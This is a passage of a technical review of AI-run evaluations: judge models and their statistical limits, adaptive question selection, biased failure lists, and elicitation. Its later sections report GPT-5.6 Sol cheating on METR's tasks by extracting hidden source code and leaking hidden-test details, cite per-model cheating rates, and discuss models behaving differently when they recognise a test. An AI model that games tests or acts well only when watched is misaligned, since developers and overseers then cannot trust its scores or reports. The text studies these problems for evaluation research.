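One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight seems to rest on a faulty question. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three views:

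- **Front:** a square base, 4 units on each side, with a triangular top 3 units high.
- **Side:** a rectangle with a triangular top, 4 units wide and 5 units tall, including the triangle.
- **Top:** a square, 4 units on each side.

Read literally, the front view is 4 + 3 = 7 units tall and the side view is 5, so no object can match both.

On a more generous reading, "4 units on each side" describes the base as seen from above, and the lower part could be 2 units high. The object would then be a 4 by 4 by 2 box with a pyramid 3 units high on top, for a total height of 5. This reading still doesn't fit exactly, because the lower part of the front view would be a rectangle rather than a square.

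GPT-4o answered that the object was a square pyramid, 3 units high from base to apex, and then gave the total height as 5. A generous reading is that it left out the box, which accounts for the other 2 units. The appendix has a longer version of the answer, in which GPT-4o added that each triangular face was 3 units high. But if the apex is 3 units above the centre of a base 4 units wide, each face is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6 units high.

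Lu and colleagues present the answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. GPT-4o had written the task and reviewed its own draft without removing the contradiction. Then, as the model being tested, it gave a fluent answer that repeated the numbers in the question. The answer was free text, so GPT-4o presumably graded it as well. The answer passed and was recorded as a success in spatial reasoning, and the researchers later picked it out by hand. Pointing out the contradiction would have been a better answer, but it might have received a lower grade.

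### How much human grading a judge can save

When no program or document can show whether an answer is correct, experts have to grade some of the answers. They can save work by having a judge model grade a large set, then correcting its pass rate with a small sample they grade themselves. Suppose the judge passes 85% of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 200, the judge passes 86% and the experts pass 80%. The judge is 6 percentage points too lenient on the sample, so the corrected estimate of the target model's pass rate is 85 − 6 = 79%.

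This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives the right result on average however biased the judge is. But it estimates the bias from only 200 expert grades, and having the judge grade another million answers doesn't make that estimate more precise.

Dorner and colleagues worked out how much the judge can help. With the best possible correction, *n* expert grades give at most the precision of

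*n* / (1 − ρ²)

expert grades used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. They then prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the target answers correctly. A judge no better than the target can therefore halve the number of expert grades needed, at best.

When the target model is strong, even an accurate judge can raise many false alarms. Suppose the target gives 900 correct and 100 wrong answers, and the judge grades 90% of each group correctly. The judge fails 90 wrong answers and 90 correct ones, so half of the answers it fails are false alarms. The squared correlation between the judge's grades and the correct grades, ρ², is about 0.39. Matching the precision of 1,000 expert grades would therefore take about 610 expert grades, even with an unlimited supply of the judge's grades.

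The limit assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that experts grade a random sample, and that the estimate is right on average. Comparing the judge with the target also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the target, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises from two to four. The remedies described earlier can do much better because they make judging an answer easier than producing one. For example, a program that adds up the rows of a number grid should almost never disagree with an expert, however strong the target is.

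Agreement with people is, by itself, weak evidence that a judge is useful, though developers often cite it in a judge's defense. In the example above, a judge that ignored the answers and passed 90% of them at random would agree with the experts 82% of the time. Its pass rate would also be correct on average, but it would save the experts no work, because they would have to do just as much grading to confirm that rate.

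High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. GPT-4's judgments matched experts' 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a test that compares chatbots' answers. A judge with that level of agreement could in principle overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so only a gap of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order. Reliably ranking models two points apart would require more than 99% agreement, unless something else is known about the judge's errors.

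Dorner and colleagues also used real grades on MMLU and MT-Bench to estimate the possible savings. The factor stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often well below two. Using the judge's confidence instead of a right-or-wrong verdict raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The mathematical limit depends on the judge's ability relative to the target's, so replacing both with newer models doesn't remove it.

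The same limit applies to human graders who aren't experts. If crowd workers are less accurate than the target, their grades can't replace many expert grades. This is another reason to be cautious about one-minute verdicts on very difficult tasks.

### Judges do better on some kinds of task

Yeadon and colleagues compared marks given by models and humans on several kinds of university and school physics work. They used five models from late 2025 as judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, as well as a committee score that averaged the models' marks.

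The models were fairly good at marking structured questions, most of which have a definite answer. On 771 university exam questions and 1,151 school and textbook questions, their marks had a rank correlation above 0.6 with human marks, even when they had no solution to consult. Official solutions made the marks more accurate. On 1,400 scientific plots, the correlation was above 0.83.

On essays, agreement between the models' marks and human marks was close to zero. Yeadon and colleagues tested models on 55 scripts of five essays each, and giving the models marking guidance didn't help. Showing them sample essays with marks brought their average mark close to the human average, but they still didn't rank the scripts in the same order as the human markers. Comparing averages would have hidden this failure. If five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, a judge that gives the same marks in reverse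 order has exactly the right average and spread.

Part of the disagreement may come from the human marks. As Yeadon and colleagues point out, a model can't agree closely with unreliable marks, and 55 scripts is a small sample. The good results are also limited because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rather than students, wrote the answers to the structured questions. Even so, the results for essays and plots differ too much to treat a judge's accuracy on one kind of task as evidence of its accuracy on another.

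Foster and colleagues found much better agreement on open-ended questions about language and literature. They gave the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, an ideal answer by the expert who wrote each question, and it ranked 17 models almost exactly as the human assessors did. This is consistent with the essay result because averaging over more than 200 questions smooths out many individual errors, and the models differed widely in ability, from untuned base models that could answer almost nothing to Claude Fable 5. The humans and Sol also graded different sets of answers, because Sol's set came from reworded questions, so the near-identical rankings don't establish how often the two would agree on a single answer.

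Differences between tasks also make it harder to correct for a judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of a model's score. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers, 10% of wrong ones, and 82% of all answers. In the simplest version of this method, the model's true score is then (0.82 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.90. But if the judge passes far more of the wrong answers to hard questions, one pair of error rates won't fit the whole test, so the paper includes a version that lets the rates vary between groups of answers.

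Correcting for a judge's known preference can make its results worse if the reference ratings share that preference. Judges often favour long answers, for example. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), adjusting for length improved the results on a test where length was unrelated to quality. It worsened them on a set of machine-written summaries, because human raters also scored longer summaries higher (a correlation of 0.79). On another set, with seven answers to each prompt, the adjusted judge found 52% of the two best answers, down from 58%. The "correct" ranking for that set came from GPT-4, which also rewarded detail.

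## Choosing the next question from the target's answers

When the target in the date example missed the question about January 1900, the evaluator model wrote more questions about century years because the developer wanted to know where the target fails. If the developer had wanted an accurate score for date arithmetic from as few questions as possible, the evaluator should have asked something the target had roughly an even chance of getting right. If the aim had been to find out how much the target knows about calendars, the evaluator could have moved on to related facts, such as when Russia gave up the Julian calendar, and asked harder questions after correct answers and easier ones after wrong answers.

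The aims of finding weaknesses and measuring ability conflict. A question that the target always fails reveals a weakness, but it barely helps measure ability, because much weaker models and somewhat stronger ones would fail it too.

### Searching for failures

Brown and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, call their method task elicitation. It starts from a seed benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers and a rubric that describes the kind of task to look for, such as interpreting a contract. The target answers the seed questions and writes out its reasoning, and a program grades the answers. The search then repeats these steps:

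1. The program picks some seed questions that the target got right and some that it got wrong. It shows them to the evaluator with the target's answers, grades and reasoning.
2. The evaluator writes a hypothesis about the target's weakness, in plain English that also goes into the capability profile. In one legal run, the hypothesis was that the target mishandles clauses that look alike but differ in wording.
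3. The evaluator writes a new question to test the hypothesis.
4. A strong judge model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checks that the question has a correct answer, belongs to the field and is difficult enough.
5. An embedding model compares the question with the seed questions and with earlier new ones. If it is too similar to any of them, the program picks different examples and the evaluator tries again.
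6. The target answers, and the evaluator uses the result to revise its hypothesis.

The judge rejected 40% to 70% of proposed questions, depending on the field, and the similarity check removed another 20% to 50%. Without the similarity check, an evaluator could take one question that the target fails, reword it fifty times, and count each version as a separate failure.

Brown and colleagues tuned the judge's instructions on seed questions to which they had added small errors. They also asked 20 people to check 20 questions from a run based on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The majority agreed with the judge on all 20, but average agreement between checkers was only 71%, so some questions were probably debatable.

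The evaluator wrote much harder questions when it could see which seed questions the target had failed, and it did best with about 16 to 32 examples. Also showing it the target's reasoning made legal questions harder still, both when GPT-4o examined Llama 3.1 405B and when it examined another copy of itself. Brown and colleagues then tried using the target's reasoning to choose the examples, with an embedding model to find seed questions on which the target had reasoned similarly. The results were mixed to positive for questions about truthfulness, but legal questions generally got no harder. The researchers attributed this to the limits of the embedding model and the similarity of the legal seed questions.

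The legal questions also transferred well to models other than the target. More generally, transfer depended on how strong the other models were compared with the target. Transfer makes questions more useful as a hard test for many models but less useful for describing one model. If every model fails a question about nested exceptions, the question is hard for models in general, or its answer key is wrong.

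In forecasting, task elicitation can find failures without an answer key. The target estimates the probability of one event, the probability of a second event if the first happens, and the probability of both. The first two numbers multiplied together should equal the third. Suppose a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing the lower house, a 50% chance of then passing the upper house, and a 50% chance of passing both. The last figure should be 30%. Brown and colleagues score each violation with the formula

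*v* = |*ab* − *c*| / √(*ab*(*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)) + *c*(1 − *c*))

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the three estimates. (The full version adds a small constant under the root.) For the bill, *v* is 0.20 / 0.63, or about 0.32. The evaluator studied the ten worst of 100 seed questions and wrote new ones until 30 had scores above 0.30. DeepSeek-R1 found violations almost twice as large, on average, as Llama 3.1 70B did in the same role, so the apparent weakness of a target depends partly on who is looking.

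A run uses about a million input tokens to produce around 50 questions. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that these sets are small and noisy compared with ordinary benchmarks.

### Measuring ability with few questions

Exams such as the GRE and GMAT have long used a candidate's earlier answers to choose later questions. The statistics behind them, called item response theory, treat each answer as evidence about a single underlying ability. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

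*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, *b* is the difficulty of the question on the same scale, and *a* is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, *p* is 0.5. The information that one answer gives about θ is

*a*²*p*(1 − *p*)

This is largest when *p* is 0.5 and falls towards zero when the result is almost certain. For a question with *a* = 1.5:

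| Difficulty compared with ability | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Two units too easy | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| One unit too hard | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Two units too hard | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Ten questions at the right level give a total of 5.6 and a standard error of about 0.42. Reaching the same standard error with questions that are two units too hard would take about 55 of them.

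Discrimination matters just as much. A question at exactly the right level with *a* = 0.5 provides only 0.06 units of information, a ninth as much as the question in the table. Ambiguous questions tend to have low discrimination because able models fail them almost as often as weak ones. If the answer key is wrong, the better models may even fail more often, which would make *a* negative and reveal the error.

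The formula includes difficulty, so evaluators can use it to compare models that have answered different questions. Passing half of a hard set may show more ability than passing 80% of an easy one. But item response theory assumes that one number describes a model's ability well enough. If a target that is excellent at dates misses an easy-looking question about 1900, the theory treats the miss mostly as bad luck, but someone looking for failures would find it the most interesting answer so far.

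Generated tests also pose a practical difficulty, because the values of *a* and *b* come from many earlier answers to the same question, and a question the evaluator has just written has no earlier answers.

### Ordering tasks at a chosen difficulty

*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by predicting a task's difficulty before anyone writes it, then correcting the prediction with the results. The tasks are in defensive computer security. A coding agent receives a working program, typically about a thousand lines long, and has to find and repair the flaws planted in it. Hidden tests check that the program still works and that the flaws are gone.

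All the agents first attempt a varied batch of 150 tasks. From the results, the program estimates every agent's ability and every task's difficulty and discrimination. It then looks for levels of ability at which there are many agents but little information:

gap at θ = share of agents with ability near θ / information from existing tasks at θ

The full formula also averages over the uncertainty in the estimates and adds a small constant to the denominator. Suppose 30% of agents have abilities near 0, where the tasks supply 6 units of information, and 20% have abilities near 1, where they supply only 1 unit. The gap is 0.30/6 = 0.05 at the first level and 0.20/1 = 0.20 at the second, so the next tasks should have a difficulty of 1, even though fewer agents are at that level.

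If the pool has no suitable tasks, the program requests new ones. It keeps a rough record of how difficulty has varied with the kind of flaw, the kind of software, and settings such as the number of files and planted flaws. It picks the combination whose predicted difficulty and discrimination are closest to those required, and a team of five agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna, builds the task. The agents being tested attempt it, and their results update both the ability estimates and the record.

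To test whether the settings control difficulty, Luo and colleagues made easy, medium and hard versions of 30 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each version five times and passed 44.0% of attempts on the easy versions, 27.3% on the medium and 13.3% on the hard. The three versions ranked in the intended order in 22 of the 30 sets, so the settings control difficulty well on average but not reliably for a single task. Some of the misordering is probably noise, because each version had only five attempts.

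Adaptive ordering needed 244 tasks to shrink the largest gap to 30% of its starting size. Making tasks at random took 328, and planning them all at the outset took 346. Every method began with the same 150 tasks, so the adaptive one needed 94 more, about half as many as the others (178 and 196). However, the adaptive method tries to reduce this gap, so its advantage on this measure is unsurprising.

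A second experiment is more convincing. Luo and colleagues kept three of their nine models out of task construction, then estimated those models' abilities from a growing selection of the finished tasks. Adaptive selection came within the target error after 140 tasks, compared with 181 for random selection and 194 for a fixed order. They treated the estimate from all 353 tasks as the "true" ability, so the experiment shows that a shorter test can reproduce the result of a longer one, but not that the longer one measures security skill correctly.

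The ability estimates may also depend on the statistical model. Luo and colleagues tried a simpler model, in which every task has the same discrimination, and a richer one, in which an agent can be better at some programming languages or kinds of flaw than others. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.98. For these agents, at least, a single number seems to be a fair summary of which is better overall.

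The finished pool is still rather hard for all the agents. The best combination of model and agent software passed 28.3% of the tasks, whereas a test perfectly matched to the agents would have pass rates closer to 50%.

When testing agents, using fewer tasks saves more money than making the tasks cheaply. Building a task cost about 64 cents, or $226 for all 353. Luo and colleagues estimated that running nine models on them once with each of two kinds of agent software would cost about $5,000.

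### Finding the edge of what a model knows

*JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1 to interview the target model, asking harder questions on the same subject when it answers well. The interview begins with three questions from an existing benchmark. GPT-4.1 then asks up to three rounds of follow-up questions, choosing the difficulty of each from the target's average score so far.

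A correct answer earns 1 point on an easy question, 1.5 on a medium one and 2 on a hard one, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Benchmark questions without a difficulty label count as medium. The next question is easy if the average score is 0.5 or less, medium if it is above 0.5 but no more than 1, and hard if it is above 1.

Suppose the target gets two of the three opening questions right. It has 3 points from three questions, an average of 1, so the first follow-up is medium. If it gets that right, its average rises to 4.5 / 4 = 1.125, and the next question is hard. If it then gets the hard question wrong, its average falls to 4.5 / 5 = 0.9, and the last question is medium again.

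The rule is simple, but it adjusts slowly. A target that misses all three opening questions and then answers every follow-up correctly has averages of 0, 0.25 and 0.4 before the three rounds, so it gets three easy questions and can never show that it can answer a medium one. The difficulty labels are also only instructions to GPT-4.1. "Easy" means looking up a fact in the source text and "hard" means complex reasoning, but the method doesn't estimate each question's actual difficulty from the results.

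The system keeps follow-ups on related subjects by building a network of the people, diseases and other things named in the benchmark's reference texts, and linking those that appear together. For a question about an abdominal injury, it might move from "closed abdominal injury" to "duodenal injury" and give GPT-4.1 the passages on both. In one medical interview, the target failed every question that involved both, which located the gap much more precisely than the first wrong answer had.

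At the end, GPT-4.1 writes an assessment and some advice. Shi and colleagues tested the assessments indirectly. They gave the advice to the target, asked it the original benchmark questions again, and counted an improvement as a sign that the interview had found a real gap. MedQA contains questions from medical licensing exams, and the questions in MultiHop-RAG combine facts from several news articles. The scores before and after were:

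| Target | MedQA | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Flash | 80.1% → 92.8% | 51.3% → 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% → 92.4% | 68.9% → 75.6% |
| Qwen3 | 91.7% → 96.4% | 63.7% → 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0% → 94.6% | 62.3% → 71.8% |

The advice might give away the answers. GPT-4.1 had instructions not to reveal them, but its input included the questions and the target's mistakes. To test this, Shi and colleagues gave the target only advice that came from other questions on related subjects. The gains fell from 9.1 to 7.1 points for GLM-4-Flash and from 6.9 to 5.6 for GPT-4.1, so leaked answers can't explain most of the improvement.

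A page of sound medical tips might help a model even if it didn't address that model's particular gaps, so useful advice doesn't prove that the diagnosis was accurate. A fairer comparison would include equally detailed advice drawn from another model's interview.

The interview itself contributed only part of the gain. On MedQA, GLM-4-Flash improved by 12.7 points after a full interview and by 6.4 after advice based on the opening questions alone. For GPT-4.1, the gains were 7.5 and 4.9 points. Adjusting the difficulty, rather than asking follow-ups at a fixed level, accounted for 3.1 points with GLM-4-Flash and half a point with GPT-4.1. The choice of what to ask about next seems to have mattered more than the difficulty of the question.

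The follow-up questions did hold up well against contamination. Shi and colleagues trained three small models on the benchmark questions, which raised their MultiHop-RAG scores by 33 to 43 points. The same models' scores on the first round of follow-ups changed by −5 to +6 points. Sun and colleagues had found that no way of rewriting questions reliably withstood such training, so asking about neighbouring facts may be a better defence than rephrasing them. But the two experiments used different measures, since Shi and colleagues compared only total scores.

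### Why a list of failures exaggerates

Any search that keeps the questions a target fails will also keep some that it failed by accident. Suppose a target faces 1,000 questions. On 900 of them it gives the right answer 95% of the time, and on the other 100 only 20% of the time. After one attempt at each, it has failed about

900 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.80 = 45 + 80 = 125 questions.

An evaluator that keeps these 125 as its hard set has a test on which the target scored zero. But 45 of them, more than a third, are questions that the target nearly always gets right. If it takes the same test again, it will pass about

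45 × 0.95 + 80 × 0.20 = 59 questions, or 47%.

The target has not changed. It scored zero only because the evaluator chose questions on which it had scored zero. The same thing happens when a teacher picks the pupils with the lowest marks on one exam and they do better on the next.

The harm depends on how people use the list. A person who reads all 125 questions to find a pattern will waste time on accidental failures but may still spot the real weakness. Reporting "0% on hard questions" gives the wrong score, and a developer who tries to fix the model will see the score rise to 47% whether or not the fix worked.

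Brown and colleagues' forecasting search has this feature, since it continued until 30 questions had passed a threshold. They took five forecasts for each question, which makes chance results less common, but a search that discards enough questions will still tend to keep those on which the forecasts were bad by chance.

### Ranking other models on one model's errors

A set of one model's failures is even less suitable for comparing that model with others. Suppose models A and B both pass 87.5% of the same 1,000 questions. Each has a 20% chance of passing any of the 100 questions in its weak area and a 95% chance of passing any other question, and the two weak areas don't overlap. The evaluator keeps the 125 questions that A failed. On a fresh attempt, A passes 47% of them and B passes about 92%, because most of them are outside B's weak area. A test built from B's failures would favor A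 instead. The fresh attempt corrects for A's chance failures, but the questions still come mostly from A's weak area.

Researchers ran into this problem before language models wrote tests. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took four existing benchmarks and removed the questions that were easy for one chosen model. To find those questions, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of each question and dropped the ones the classifiers usually got right. They repeated this for 18 models, then ranked all 18 on the remaining questions.

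Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest model filtered the questions, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The order of the models changed from one filter to the next, partly because their scores were now so close that a few questions could move a model several places.

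Filtering hurt the model used as the filter the most. Each model dropped several places in the ranking when it was the filter, except for the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and none rose. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in ANLI, for which people had written questions to fool particular models. On the two rounds written against the model RoBERTa-Large, most models performed about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse than that, which a mere lack of ability would not explain.

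Filtering also left a higher share of doubtful questions. Five people had labelled each item in two of the benchmarks, and the stronger the filter, the less the labellers agreed about the items that remained. Items with low agreement could be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

The models in that study were small by current standards, and the researchers trained each one separately for each task, so the size of the effects may differ for current models. More recently, in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky and Gureeva (2025) made small changes to MMLU questions that kept the meaning but were designed to affect one model more than others. They found that such changes could noticeably alter the ranking.

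Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to measure how hard the set is. Choosing questions from several models' failures should spread the disadvantage, but they point out that it won't remove the bias towards disputed items.

The bias can also raise the scores of the models used to choose the questions. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused, then checked whether this gave those families an advantage in refusing. Models from the five families scored well above the three from other families, but the five included the strong Claude and GPT models, which might have done better on any set of questions. A more direct check compares the exact version used as a filter with other versions from the same family, but this was possible only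 for Claude.

### Checking a suspected weakness

The simplest way to remove accidental failures is to repeat the questions. In their contamination experiment, Shi and colleagues asked each question five times and counted it as correct if at least three answers were right. If the target in the earlier example took all 1,000 questions under that rule, it would fail only about one of the 900 easy questions and about 94 of the 100 hard ones. If it then tried the failed questions once more, it would answer about 21% of them correctly, close to its true rate of 20% on the hard questions.

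That takes 5,000 answers. Asking only the 125 failed questions a second time takes 125 more. The target will fail about 66 of them again, and only about two of those will be accidents. Whichever method the evaluator uses, it should calculate the reported score from attempts made after it has finished choosing the questions.

Repeating a question doesn't reveal a wrong answer key, because a target that keeps giving the right answer will be marked wrong every time. If ten of the 900 easy questions had wrong keys, they would be 1% of the original 1,000 but almost 10% of the questions the target failed under the five-attempt rule. Someone has to check the keys of the selected questions again, because errors are much more common among them.

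Repeated attempts show that the target fails these particular questions, but a developer usually wants to know whether it fails that kind of question. To find out, the evaluator should write new questions from the same hypothesis and count every sound one, including those the target passes. In the date example, the miss on January 1900 suggested the hypothesis, and the target then missed seven of the eight new questions that tested it. If it missed only 5% of such questions, the chance of seven or more misses in eight would be less than one in a hundred million.

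The first miss shouldn't be part of the estimate, because it is the reason the evaluator looked there. The profile line in that example gave the result as "wrong on 8 of 9", but "wrong on 7 of 8" would have been more accurate. The difference is small here, but it grows when an evaluator tries fifty hypotheses and keeps the few that look promising. The evaluator then needs another set of new questions to test the ones it kept.

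Brown and colleagues' forecasting runs came close to this design. After finding 30 questions above the threshold, the evaluator wrote 30 more like them to enlarge the set with little extra work. If the new questions were included regardless of how the target did on them, its average on those 30 is a fair estimate, unlike its average over all 60.

New questions can show that the target does badly without showing why. To test the suspected cause, control questions leave it out and keep everything else as similar as possible. The two questions about 2000 were controls, since 2000 is a century year that had a leap day. The target got both right, which fits the idea that it treats every century year as a leap year and rules out a general difficulty with century years.

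Suppose an evaluator thinks that a target can't follow contract clauses with nested exceptions, and the target fails 60% of new questions about them. If the target also fails 55% of control questions, which use equally long clauses without exceptions, clause length is a better explanation. If it fails only 10% of the controls, the exceptions probably matter. The evaluator should write the controls before it sees the target's answers to the new questions, because otherwise it could choose easy controls that exaggerate the contrast.

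A weakness that passes all these checks is a repeatable pattern of wrong answers, but the prompt's wording, a refusal or a deliberate strategy could still be causing it.

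## Why a failed question does not prove a missing ability

Suppose the developer with the invoices asks the target for the date 45 days after 20 January 2024 in three settings, 20 times in each. In the first, the target may write out its working. In the second, it must reply with the date and nothing else. In the third, it acts as a law firm's customer-service assistant, and the question becomes "Our appeal must arrive within 45 days of 20 January 2024. What is the last day?" In this invented example, the results are:

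| Setting | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working allowed | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Date only | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Law firm | 2 | 0 | 18 |

Capability, or ability, is what a model can do under suitable conditions. The first row shows that the target can do this calculation. Performance is how well a model does under one particular set of conditions. The target scored 100%, 55% and 10% under the three sets here, if a declined question counts as a failure. A tendency (many papers say "propensity") is how often a model does something when it could do otherwise. For example, the target sent 18 of 20 clients to a solicitor.

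A test records only performance, and people infer the other two from it. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of how academic papers report the abilities of AI models, argues that a claim about ability that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about a test configuration. "Can calculate dates" should therefore read "can calculate dates when it writes out its working, without tools, in one attempt".

Earlier sections showed that chance failures and wrong answer keys also lower scores. The causes below are systematic, so asking the same question again in the same way won't reveal them.

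### Weak elicitation

A target may fail because of the format, because it lacks a tool, or because it gets only one attempt. For example, Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduces a testing tool described below, reports that two open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, often got the syntax for requesting a tool wrong when Anthropic reached them through an outside service. As a result, they could do little in the tests, and their scores were hard to interpret.

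A prompt can also suit one model better than another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well models can tell a transcript of a test from a transcript of ordinary use. A model reads the transcript and answers a few questions about it, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. An earlier project had picked five questions that suited GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. *EvalDetectBench* instead used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best set of up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, then checked each set on other transcripts.

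The fixed set of questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08 AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The choice of questions barely changed GPT-5.4's score. A fixed set can therefore change how models rank as well as lower their scores.

An evaluator model can do this tuning during the examination. It can reword the question, let the target show its working, or give it a calendar program. It can also allow more attempts, but this makes a lucky guess more likely. A target with a 30% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time. A target guessing at random among four choices will do so about 94% of the time.

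Follow-up questions can give the answer away, too. If the only plausible dates are 5 and 6 March, asking "Are you sure?" after a target answers 6 March suggests that the answer is 5 March. And if the evaluator helps one target more than another, the targets' scores are no longer comparable. A fairer procedure is to put the same effort into finding a good prompt for each target, then use that prompt on new questions.

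### Refusal

Many fixed tests would record the law firm's 18 refusals as 18 wrong answers. Leaving them out gives a score of 2 out of 2, which is too small a sample to show much. Reporting correct, wrong and declined answers separately is better.

An evaluator model can also follow up by asking for the same calculation about a library loan. A correct answer would show that the legal setting had caused the refusal. This works for harmless tasks, but when the subject itself is dangerous, the developer can instead give the examiner a suitable version of the model. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received both the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails.

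The models running the test can refuse as well. In some comparisons in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), up to two of 50 transcripts had no score because a judge model declined to grade them.

### Shortcuts, and the three scores of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can use a shortcut to answer a question correctly without having the ability being tested. For example, if the developer left the program that computes the answer key where the target model could run it, the target could get every date right without being able to calculate dates itself.

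METR ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

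The estimate depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the cheating runs are dropped and 80% if they count as successes. The task is beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

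Counting cheating as failure probably understates ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Finding hidden source code takes a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure. Dropping the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. Dropping them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

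METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

Models differ widely in how often they take shortcuts, so any of these rules will affect some more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% and Grok had a rate of 78%. One of the test's makers told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps, and METR also believes that a task's wording affects the rate. Cheating is thus a tendency, and it affects scores meant to measure ability.

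A loophole in a fixed test remains until someone repairs it. An evaluator model can read the target model's working, close the loophole and set the task again. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning for a similar purpose. But an evaluator that builds its own test environments can also introduce new loopholes, and a judge may not notice that the target used one.

### Scenarios that give the test away

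A model's recognition that it is being tested does little harm to the results if it simply tries its best, as a student does in an exam. Recognition matters much more when the test measures how the model behaves. For example, a model that is honest with customers only when it suspects it is being tested would pass an honesty test that it recognised.

Anthropic's two open-source tools, Petri and Bloom, mainly measure behaviour of this kind. In Petri, a person writes a short "seed instruction", for example to test whether the target endorses a bad idea from a user who claims expertise. An evaluator model, called the auditor, invents the details, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. It can return to an earlier point and try another approach. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 features by default, such as deceiving the user.

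People write the instructions because, as Anthropic found in 2025, models weren't very good at inventing strategies from scratch, and they may still not be. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

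*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage method for measuring how often one chosen behaviour occurs. One model analyses a description of the behaviour, proposes scenarios that might bring it out, and acts them out with the target. A judge then scores the results from 1 to 10. The judge can also score how unrealistic a scenario was and whether the target showed signs of recognising a test, so researchers can remove the worst cases.

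Both tools measure tendencies more than abilities. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom is less suitable for checking whether a mathematical solution is right, code works, or a task is finished. One of their four published tests does try to measure the ability to carry out a long covert task. In that test, the target receives explicit instructions to carry out the task, because a target that did nothing unprompted might be either unable or unwilling.

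Early versions of Petri's auditor asked leading questions and gave the target tools with vague names such as "analyze_documents". Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and requests a rewrite if the action is implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions with more concrete detail. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced open remarks about being tested by a median of 47.3%. They also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some targets seem to have missed them, so a lower rate of misbehaviour could simply mean that the target didn't notice the opportunity.

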